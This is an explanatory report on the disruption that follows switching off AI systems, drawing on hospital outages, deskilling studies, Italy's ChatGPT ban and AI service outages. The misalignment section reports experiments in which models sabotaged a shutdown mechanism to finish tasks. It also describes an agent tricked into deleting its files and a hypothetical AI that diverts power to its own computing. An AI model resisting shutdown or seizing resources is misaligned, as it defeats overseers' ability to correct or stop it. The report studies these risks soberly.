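# Vulnerability in the period after AI systems are switched off

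## What happens when an AI system is switched off

Organisations now leave many routine judgements to artificial intelligence (AI), such as which patient a nurse should see first or which payments a bank should hold for review. Sometimes they have to switch a system off because it is faulty, its supplier breaks a contract, or a regulator orders a halt. Switching it off is usually quick, but the work keeps arriving, and whoever takes it over tends to be slower at first and to make more mistakes.

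The *degraded window* is the time from switching off an AI system until the service it supported is back at a stable level and no backlog remains. The *backlog* is work that arrived during the window and hasn't been done yet. The *fallback* is whatever does the work once the AI is off. An organisation is in *manual operation* when its fallback is only people and conventional tools. A *withdrawal* is a decision to stop using an AI system, wholly or in part, whereas an outage is a failure that nobody chose.

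No society has yet switched off AI that it deeply depends on, so most of the evidence comes from short AI outages and from failures of other automation, such as hospital record systems. Neither is a perfect stand-in, because in an outage everybody is working to restore the same system, while after a withdrawal the people in charge may not want it back.

### One hospital, from halt to recovery

A hypothetical hospital carries out 200 scheduled appointments and operations a day, in addition to treating emergency cases. An AI system triages the emergency arrivals, ranking them by urgency, and books beds, scans and operating theatres. The medical director learns that for some weeks the system has ranked women with chest pain too low, and she orders it switched off.

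The halt takes minutes. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt machines, Perez (2026) counts at least six places where someone can halt an AI system that acts through other software, from the model itself down to the power supply. Halting the system at any of them does not undo what it has already done. In the invented hospital, the scheduler has moved forty appointments that morning and texted the patients, and somebody has to find those changes and decide which to keep.

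The next step is the handover. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) points out that simply ceasing to control something can be extremely unsafe, as with a moving car or aircraft. People want a shutdown to include a safe handoff to humans or to another AI system. The paper compares this to covering for an employee who leaves without notice, because the instructions have to make sense to colleagues with less context and perhaps less experience. The hospital's nurses know how to do triage, but at ten in the morning they lack the current list of who is waiting, for what, and which beds the scheduler has promised to whom.

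When a system stops without anyone switching it off, finding out what has failed can take time. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour failure of a clinical information system, not an AI, in a London intensive care unit. The unit had a plan and switched to paper. But the network had failed only in some places and the hospital had no general plan, so it took longer to diagnose whether the network or the main server was at fault.

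Then the hospital runs a reduced service. Staff rank emergency patients by hand, planners book operating theatres by telephone, and scheduled work drops from 200 cases a day to 120, so postponed cases pile up. After a few weeks staff get quicker, and the hospital starts clearing the backlog with weekend clinics while clerks type the paper notes into the computer.

The window can close in two ways. The hospital may bring back a corrected system, or it may decide to do without one permanently and handle, say, 170 cases a day. In the second case, it has to refer thirty patients a day elsewhere or hire more people. Otherwise the queue never empties and, by the definition above, the window stays open.

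### Depth, duration and exposure

A real case gives some sense of scale, though it too concerns electronic health records and not AI. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) describes a Swedish county of 457,000 inhabitants whose records system went down in November 2017, when the researchers happened to be measuring workload there. The county had planned 44 hours of downtime for an update, but the new version needed more server capacity than the county had, and the downtime grew to 96 hours.

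Patients kept coming to the three emergency departments at about the usual rate. The department in Norrköping had nothing to replace the system's running overview of its patients, and it added one junior doctor in the daytime. Its median stay rose from 3 hours 34 minutes to 4 hours 50 minutes, and the number of patients per bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59. Linköping had a simple digital ledger and a complete extra team, and its median stay rose by 19 minutes. Motala, a small department, had a whiteboard and an extra doctor for triage, and stays there hardly changed.

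However, Motala's staff had to work harder to achieve that result. The share of their ratings that reported a high workload rose from 22.9% to 41%, a change that waiting times alone would not have revealed. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the extra staff and the stopgap ledgers helped, but they do not claim to have shown it. Motala's compact layout, which lets staff see most of the department at a glance, may also have helped.

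The damage done by a degraded window depends on its depth, its duration and its exposure to further harm. Depth is how far output falls, and duration is how long the window lasts. Exposure is easier to overlook, and covers whatever else may go wrong while staff are tired, checks are thin and spare capacity is gone. Two hospitals can lose the same number of operations over the same number of weeks, but one can end up much worse off because a bus crash or a theft of patient data happened during that time.

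A short period of vulnerability can still be very harmful if the loss of capacity is severe enough. Perez imagines an AI system that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. After someone halts the system, the plants take days to recover, and the population has no other water in the meantime. The scenario is hypothetical, but such dependence on desalination is real. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity, with no AI involved.

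All of this disruption is temporary, unlike the lasting loss of the AI's benefits. If the invented hospital gives up its AI for good and settles at 170 cases a day, it permanently loses the thirty daily cases between 170 and 200. The further fall to 120, the overtime, the lost notes and any harm that strikes in those weeks belong to the window. Preparation can shrink the window a great deal, but it does much less to recover the thirty cases, because the hospital no longer has the AI.

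The distinction also matters for proposals to slow AI down. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that restraint should ideally let existing systems keep running, because this lowers its material and political costs. A ban on building larger models forgoes future benefits, but it does not cause the period of degraded service that hospitals face when the models they already use are switched off.

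### Fallbacks and kinds of stop

People are the oldest and most flexible fallback, provided they still know how to do the job and someone has written down the procedure. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* notes that when cloud-based fertility software goes down, clinics must return to manual protocols for urgent decisions, such as when to schedule an embryo transfer. It recommends documenting those protocols beforehand.

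Conventional software can do some of the work while an AI system is off. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its whole information system for about 90 minutes, starting at 2 a.m. Staff used two emergency programs, one to look up records and one to prescribe. They issued 22 prescriptions, and carrying one out took under 19 minutes on average. This disruption was about as mild as they get, but it was also short, happened at night, and didn't require anyone to relearn anything.

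The remaining option is to switch to a weaker AI. *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, a paper on skills for health workers, describes a laminated card beside an AI triage tablet. Green means stable power and the full model, amber means a lighter model, and red means paper. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026, similarly says the Secretary of Homeland Security should consider requiring measures such as moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version.

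The weaker model keeps more of the service going than paper does, but it may share the fault that made people switch off the stronger one. If both models learned from the same records, both may rank women with chest pain too low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that a fallback has to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover.

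Whether the stop is planned or an emergency matters as much as what replaces the AI. In a planned stop, the organisation chooses the time, warns its staff and prints the lists they will need. In an emergency stop it does none of this, and it may also have to deal with the cause of the emergency. Engineers have long faced this difference. Perez explains that machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled wind-down, because abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

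A planned shutdown can also become an emergency, as happened in the Swedish county when its 44 hours ran out. Announcing the date in advance helps staff prepare, but it also lets potential attackers know when defences will be weak.

A stop can also be local, affecting one organisation or part of it, or simultaneous, affecting many users at once, as when the developer Anthropic withdrew two of its models from everyone in June 2026. If only the invented hospital has switched off, it can send patients to its neighbours and borrow their nurses. This is harder if every hospital in the region has bought the same system and stops on the same day, because the neighbours are short of nurses too. Much of the evidence comes from single hospitals, so it will tend to understate the effects of a simultaneous stop.

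### Misalignment and deterrence

The AI discussed so far has been an ordinary faulty product. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki list poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation, where a system misapplies what it has learned in new situations, among the possible causes.

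Misalignment matters for shutdown because a system can usually do more towards any aim while it is running, so a capable enough system might act to prevent its own shutdown. Perez reviews experiments on this behaviour. In one series of over 100,000 trials, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate was near 16%. The test situations are stylised and the models often show signs of suspecting a test, so these results show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is in use.

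Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a response that would outweigh its benefits. A *threat to withdraw* is a stated or implied warning that an organisation will switch off an AI system if the system or its supplier misbehaves. The threat works against a supplier in a familiar way, because the supplier would lose revenue. It can deter an AI system only if the prospect of shutdown affects the system's behaviour, which is much less settled.

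Either way, the threat has to be credible, meaning the other side must believe that the threatener will carry it out because doing so is better for them than giving in. Suppose the hospital tells its supplier to fix the triage fault by Friday or lose the contract. If ending the contract would mean six weeks of cancelled operations, the hospital may do better to put up with the fault, and a supplier who knows the hospital's staffing can work that out.

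### Further harm, and the claim to test

Vulnerability in the period after a shutdown has three main sources. One is the *cascading failure*, which causes further failures in systems that depend on the first or share its load. For example, when one hospital turns ambulances away, the next hospital fills up. Perez notes that California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres, but restoring the services that depended on them is a separate task.

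Criminals and hostile states can also attack while staff are improvising, and some may be able to cause the shutdown themselves. In one case that Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

The last source of risk is a misaligned AI, either one that is only partly switched off or a different one that is still running. It could act while people are too busy to watch it, or make the period after the shutdown so painful that they switch the old system back on.

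The central claim to test is that people become reluctant to switch an AI system off if operations will suffer badly afterwards, and that others can take advantage of this reluctance. Several authors assert the first part of this claim. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, holds that people in charge may recognise that a system should go offline and still be unwilling to act. Their dependence on the system can be operational, economic, political or, when managers have staked their reputation on the project, psychological. Only operational dependence directly concerns the period after the system is switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki also expect strong practical pressure to keep a system running once important functions rely on it, though they add that independent fallbacks, retained expertise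 and rehearsed transitions can make an interruption less harmful.

These arguments are sensible, but they are not observations of anybody hesitating to switch a system off. The closest thing to a broad record partly supports a different explanation. Perez had two language models classify incidents of AI harm from a public database, and found no stop in 972 of 1,213. In 632 of those 972, a stop was possible but the legal authority or technical means to make it was missing. People who have no power to stop a system will leave it running whether or not they fear a degraded window. However, many of the incidents concern deepfakes and fraud, where no essential service depends on the AI, so the database is a poor place to look for cases such as a hospital director who had the power to switch a system off but was afraid to.

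## Why people do worse when they take over from automation

When the medical director of the invented hospital switches off the triage system, nurses who used to do triage every day take over again. There are good reasons to expect the service to be worse than it was before the hospital bought the AI, at least for a while. Psychologists worked out most of these reasons decades before AI systems of this kind existed.

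The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process partly because they think its human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. In practice, the operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

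Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires practised skill, but automation leaves operators few chances to practise. Something is also likely to be wrong with the process when an operator takes over, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but she will probably have less skill and a heavier workload. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

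Her paper relies on argument, with few measurements, and it concerns machines that fail or meet conditions they can't handle. A planned stop avoids some of these difficulties, but the staff will have had just as little practice.

### What people lack at the handover

Most immediately, people lose track of the current state. Bainbridge points out that a working operator keeps predictions and half-made decisions about what to do next in her head, rather than raw readings. These take time to build up, and operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A nurse who has been accepting the AI's ranking of patients knows the order but may not know the reasons for it, whereas if she had ranked them herself, she would know that the man in bay four looks worse than his blood pressure suggests. Drivers who take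 back the wheel of an automated car have the same problem on a much shorter timescale, since they can grip the wheel before they have worked out what the traffic is doing.

Decayed skill is a separate problem. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target, corrects, and overshoots again. Someone who has only monitored the plant for years may be inexperienced again. The extra corrections add to the workload. They also make faults harder to find, because the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last mistake.

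There may also be too few people to do the work. Suppose the hospital employed ten booking clerks before it bought the AI and now employs four. Even if refresher training brings those four back to their old speed, they can handle only 40% of the old volume.

People who take over may also lose the tools and records they relied on. Bainbridge warns about operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency. The Norrköping emergency department similarly lost its running overview of patients during the Swedish records breakdown. Automation can also hide a developing problem, because a controller that keeps correcting a drifting variable keeps people from seeing it drift. The hospital's scheduler, for example, might have been masking a shortage of scanner slots by constantly moving appointments. When it stops, the planners have to deal with the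 shortage without any record of it.

When an AI is switched off, it is easy to forget to give someone the authority to make its decisions, because the AI never formally had that authority. While the hospital's scheduler was running, departments accepted its bookings, so nobody had to decide whether the surgeon or the emergency physician got the last bed. With the scheduler off, someone has to decide, and the hospital may never have said who. As Bainbridge notes, calling a supervisor helps only if she has kept up her own knowledge.

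Experiments reveal little about staffing or authority, since the experimenter usually fixes both in advance. They are much better at measuring awareness and skill.

### Experiments with older automation

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, from systems that only gather information to systems that choose an action and carry it out. In nine of them, the automation worked reliably for a while and then failed completely, so participants had to do the task by hand. None of the automation was a present-day AI system.

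The analysis used rankings because the original papers seldom reported the size of their effects. Its measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no relation. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected the action. Their averages were +0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure comes from six studies at most.

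At the hospital, this would mean that staff struggle more with the bookings, which the AI made by itself, than with the triage list, which a nurse still had to act on. But tau measures how consistently performance gets worse, not by how much, so it could be −0.90 even if the loss is small.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose the studies for their meta-analysis by reasonable criteria. They object that the studies do not support conclusions about complex workplaces, which in their view differ from simple systems in kind and not just in degree. The objection is serious because all but four of the experiments used students as participants, and people who have just learned a task for an experiment have no long-held skill to lose. The results are therefore better evidence about lost awareness than about decayed skill.

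Airline pilots are a better group for studying decayed skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with all the automatic aids off to keep their skills sharp. Even so, the pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact.

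When the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and moves from one waypoint to the next, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. They could still operate the old radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

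The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify instrument faults, then introduced such faults. When the airspeed readings failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off four or more times. So these very experienced pilots noticed the fault promptly but had trouble working out what to do about it.

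The experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show that automation caused these problems. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. But the split between handling and thinking matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying altogether for four months. Their well-learned hand-eye skills survived, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of position deteriorated significantly.

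If this also holds for AI, people will be a less reliable fallback, because organisations mostly give AI tasks that involve thinking.

### The endoscopists

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine now does it. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI which marks possible polyps on the screen. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without the AI.

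In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025).

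This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other way the patients may have differed. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which might be regression to the mean. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that designs like this can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or background trends.

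Two details in the study's figures make it seem less likely that lost skill is the whole explanation. First, the centres switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, which gave them a lot of practice working unaided. Second, the detection rate in examinations with the AI on was 25.3%, still below the rate before the AI was introduced. This could mean that the doctors' skill had declined by more than the AI could make up for, but a change in the patients could also explain it.

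Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest instead that doctors with a reliable tool practise the tool's part of the job less and shift their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the institution does not preserve the abilities it will need when the AI is absent. Even if they are right, doctors in a hospital that has just switched its AI off still have to shift their attention back. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

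There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched cases. Unaided detection did not decline after the AI came in, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI, which is a reason for some caution. Together, the two studies suggest that doctors may do worse without an AI after getting used to it, but nobody has yet shown how common or how large the effect is.

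*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes an experiment in which teams receive a tool in random order and researchers test everyone without it at intervals, on comparable cases.

### Experiments that take an AI assistant away

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but those done so far have been short and used simple tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some alone. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems unaided.

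In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for those who never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with an AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. The weakest participants therefore tended to remain in the AI group but be excluded from the other. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before anyone used the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in how often people skipped a problem was no longer statistically significant.

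The corrected result, a loss of six percentage points, is the one to use. The loss is modest, but it followed only ten minutes of exposure. People do not forget how to add fractions that quickly, so it cannot be decay of an old skill. It may instead have arisen because the participants without AI had just practised on eleven problems, while those with AI had become used to quick answers. The 189 people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while the 82 who asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person who asks for answers. Payment also did not depend on correct solutions, so participants had less reason to persist than a triage nurse would.

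Other experiments have had different results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that earlier AI use harmed performance once the assistant was gone, and earlier use slightly helped participants with less education. However, the follow-up came immediately and asked about the same problem they had just worked on with the AI, so it was closer to a test of what they remembered than of whether they could do a new task.

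Learners seem to be at greater risk. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a trial of almost 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 got 48% higher practice grades, but after losing it they scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had never had it. The review also reports a trial in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help later scored about 50% on a skills quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without it. But customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down, and may have learned good answers from it.

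Managers may not anticipate the loss. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher while using AI than they later did alone. Participants who had not asked for AI scored slightly higher later, because they were still improving. A hospital that judges its nurses' readiness by how well triage goes with the AI running will overestimate how well they can do it without the AI.

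### How long each loss lasts

Awareness comes back fastest. Bainbridge's fifteen to thirty minutes is a reasonable guide for one person and one process, provided the information is available. If the only list of promised beds was in the scheduler, awareness won't return until somebody has walked round the wards and rebuilt it. A director can in principle settle authority in a minute by naming a person in charge. Whether the effect that Liu and colleagues measured fades as quickly is unknown, since they tested people only once, straight after removing the AI.

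Decayed skill takes longer to repair, and the delay depends on how far it has decayed. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who stopped using a skill. After a year without use, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a large fall. The paper fits a curve to this trend in which the loss after *t* days is

*A*(1 − e^(−*mt*)),

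where *A* is the total eventual loss and *m* sets the speed. Half of the eventual loss has happened after about 48 days for cognitive skills and about 106 days for physical ones. On those figures, three months of disuse would cost a person 73% of the eventual loss in a cognitive skill, but only 44% in a physical one.

These numbers describe complete disuse. The skills of a nurse who checks the AI's rankings, and sometimes overrules them, should decay more slowly. The numbers also measure forgetting, not relearning. Relearning is often quicker because the knowledge is still there but hard to retrieve. For skills such as diagnosis and planning, a plausible estimate is that relearning takes weeks of practice, mainly because the difficult cases take time to come up. Classroom teaching alone won't shorten this much. Bainbridge argued that people retain such knowledge only if they use it and see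 the results. People can get some of this practice by rehearsing before a shutdown.

Organisations have a short-term reason to let workers' skills erode. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a worker's skill grows when her engagement in the task is above a certain threshold and erodes when it is below. If she is less capable than the AI, engaging her slows the work now and the benefit comes only later. This trade-off comes from a model, not from measurements, but it is easy to recognise. For example, a manager who insists on manual triage every Friday will have worse figures on those days.

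Some losses can't be repaired within the degraded window. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The Polish endoscopists, who had an average of 27.6 years of experience, learned to find adenomas long before the AI existed and could presumably do it again with practice. A doctor who has only ever worked with the AI must learn the skill from the beginning, as the students and developers in the review would have to. If the experienced doctors have retired, there may be nobody to teach her. The hospital then has to recruit from elsewhere or wait as long as training takes.

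### Why a team can lose more than its members

Almost all of these experiments tested people one at a time. Hospitals, banks and air traffic control centres work in teams, and a team's performance can fall by more than the sum of its members' individual losses.

One reason is that colleagues rely on each other to catch mistakes, and they all get worse at the same time. Suppose a nurse misranks 50 patients in every 1,000, and a second nurse who checks her work misses one mistake in ten. Five patients in 1,000 stay misranked. Now suppose the AI is switched off and both nurses' error rates double, so that the first misranks 100 patients and the second misses one mistake in five. The number of uncaught mistakes rises from five to twenty. Either nurse's decline alone would have added five mistakes, but together they add fifteen. The true figure could be higher, because this calculation assumes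 that the nurses err independently, and two people working from the same outdated bed list will tend to make the same mistake.

The simulator experiment with airline pilots shows how they perform without a colleague's help. The second pilot was working for the researchers and had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. A real copilot would do both, and would have helped correct some of the navigation errors. But a copilot can only help in this way if they have kept skills that the captain has lost, even though both have been flying with the same automation.

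Coordination also becomes harder. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) explains that experienced teams rely on a shared picture of the work. Members anticipate what the others need without asking, which leaves them free to concentrate on the task. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. As an illustration, suppose five hospital departments all read from and write to one scheduler, so there are five connections to maintain. If the scheduler is switched off and the departments have to agree by telephone, there are ten possible pairs, and with ten departments there are 45. Even if staff in every department do their own jobs as quickly as before, the hospital will be slower, because the scheduler was doing coordination that was nobody's job.

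The people who have kept the most skill may also be slowed down by helping everyone else. If only one of five senior nurses remembers the old triage protocol, the other four will keep interrupting her to ask about it, and she will see fewer patients even though she is the best at triage.

Teams can still be a reasonable fallback. A team's performance can fall less than its members' individual performance if somebody has time to spare and can step in where the work is going wrong, as the additional doctors in Linköping and Motala may have done. Testing staff one at a time is therefore a poor way to predict how a department will cope.

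## How far output fell when AI or other automation was withdrawn

Researchers can also learn how people cope by studying whole workplaces that lost a system they were using. Hospitals and companies rarely let researchers switch off their systems, so the evidence comes mostly from natural experiments, in which an outside event takes a system away from one group of people and leaves a similar group with it. A government ban, breakdowns at AI companies and criminal attacks on hospitals have produced usable numbers. Only the ban was a withdrawal, and a regulator, not the AI's users, ordered it.

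### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot ChatGPT, saying there was no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. Access returned four weeks later, after the developer, OpenAI, responded to the authority's concerns.

The ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours using a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if activity fell by 2% in France and 7% in Italy over the same days, they would attribute the extra five percentage points to the ban.

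Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub publicly records much of what its users do and when. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

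On an average day, about 2.4% of users published a release, meaning a packaged version of a program for other people to install. The ban lowered this share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or about half. There was no significant change in total activity, or in releases by users who listed no employer or other organisation. The estimated fall in releases is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. It was the only statistically significant effect of the ban among the eight that the paper reports for those two days. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

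A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and covered four working days on each side of the ban. The main outcomes were now whether a user did any productive work on a given day and how many of the user's proposed changes project owners accepted. Releases were no longer a main outcome in their own right.

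In this larger analysis, the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. But Italians closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs or requests. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.42%, or nearly a third.

Experienced users produced about as much as before. Less experienced users (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some output-related work in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. But they accept that ChatGPT may instead have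 been a distraction.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about novices. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code and changes proposed to other people's projects. Italian users' productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. The drop was 15.2% among novices, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

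Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period to study, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their own weekly estimates do not fit this explanation well. Productivity was down by about 8% in the first week of the ban, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth, so the largest fall came in the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky had studied.

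One team recorded whether people worked at all, while the other counted how much they did. This doesn't seem to explain the different results, because Kreitmeir and Raschky say that their findings were similar when they used counts. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined novices differently, and it isn't clear which of these choices matters. Based on both papers, the ban probably reduced total output by between 0% and 10%. The 50% figure isn't a good estimate of lost output.

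### Why the ban is a weak guide to today

The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release. Nearly everyone in these studies with more than a few months' experience had learned to program without it, and few employers can have reorganised their work around it by then. There had been no time for the loss of skills and staff that makes a handover difficult.

Italy's ChatGPT ban was also easy to get round. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many employers forbid these tools on work computers, so some people did lose access, but the researchers could not identify them.

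Other AI tools remained available too, although the two teams disagree about which. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Italians could still use the chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues say that Bard launched in Europe only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024, and conclude that there was no other general-purpose chatbot to switch to. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. The difference is well within the margin of error, so Copilot may or may not have reduced the loss.

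In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had probably lost the two days to finding ways round the ban. If so, output recovered because people got the AI back, and the speed of the recovery is weak evidence of how well they could work without it. The invented hospital could not recover this way, because its director switched off the triage system for being faulty and would not want nurses to find a way of using it anyway.

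### Outages at AI companies

Outages of AI services are more recent and much more common than bans. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026. It lists 175 disruptions to OpenAI's services for software developers that lasted between one hour and one day, averaging about five hours. Anthropic had 303, averaging just under three hours.

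Wu measured what people did during these outages by studying traders on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared public ledger. These traders run automated programs that profit from, for example, brief price differences between exchanges. The programs are stored on the ledger, so anyone can see when a trader releases a new one and when existing ones trade. Wu could therefore separate the outages' effect on writing software from their effect on running it.

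An eight-hour outage reduced the number of accounts releasing a new trading program that day to 0.67 of its usual level (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). The figure was 0.82 the next day, 0.66 on the second day after the outage and 1.23 on the third. If 100 accounts would normally have released a program on each of those four days, Wu's estimates give a total of 338 instead of 400.

The overall loss was about 15%, or roughly six-tenths of a normal day's releases, from an outage that lasted a third of a day. The confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 30.6%, so the true loss could be close to zero. The rebound on the third day was not statistically significant. The estimates stop there, so traders may have caught up further later.

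In the second dip, releases were down by a third even though the AI had been working again for more than a day. Wu explains that an outage delays both programs in final testing, which would have come out that day, and programs at an earlier stage, which would have come out a day or two later. An organisation that looks only at the first day's output could therefore think the disruption is over before some of its effects have appeared.

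The programs already in use kept trading normally during outages, with price-difference trades at 0.99 of their usual rate. These programs have to react within milliseconds, but a request to a cloud-based language model takes seconds, so the traders use AI to write the programs, not to run them. If an organisation uses AI only to design or build things, its existing products should keep working after a shutdown and the losses will appear gradually. The invented hospital would be affected immediately because its AI makes decisions about patients as they arrive.

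There are reasons to be careful with Wu's numbers. Traders released fewer than four of these programs a day on average, so a fall of a third means about one fewer a day. The ledger doesn't record who used which AI service, so Wu infers from the timing that the traders used one. The same traders' releases of contracts unrelated to trading showed no comparable fall once Wu limited the influence of a few accounts that released them in bulk. Wu takes this as a sign that the traders could still release software in general. But if they also used AI to write those contracts, those releases should have fallen somewhat too.

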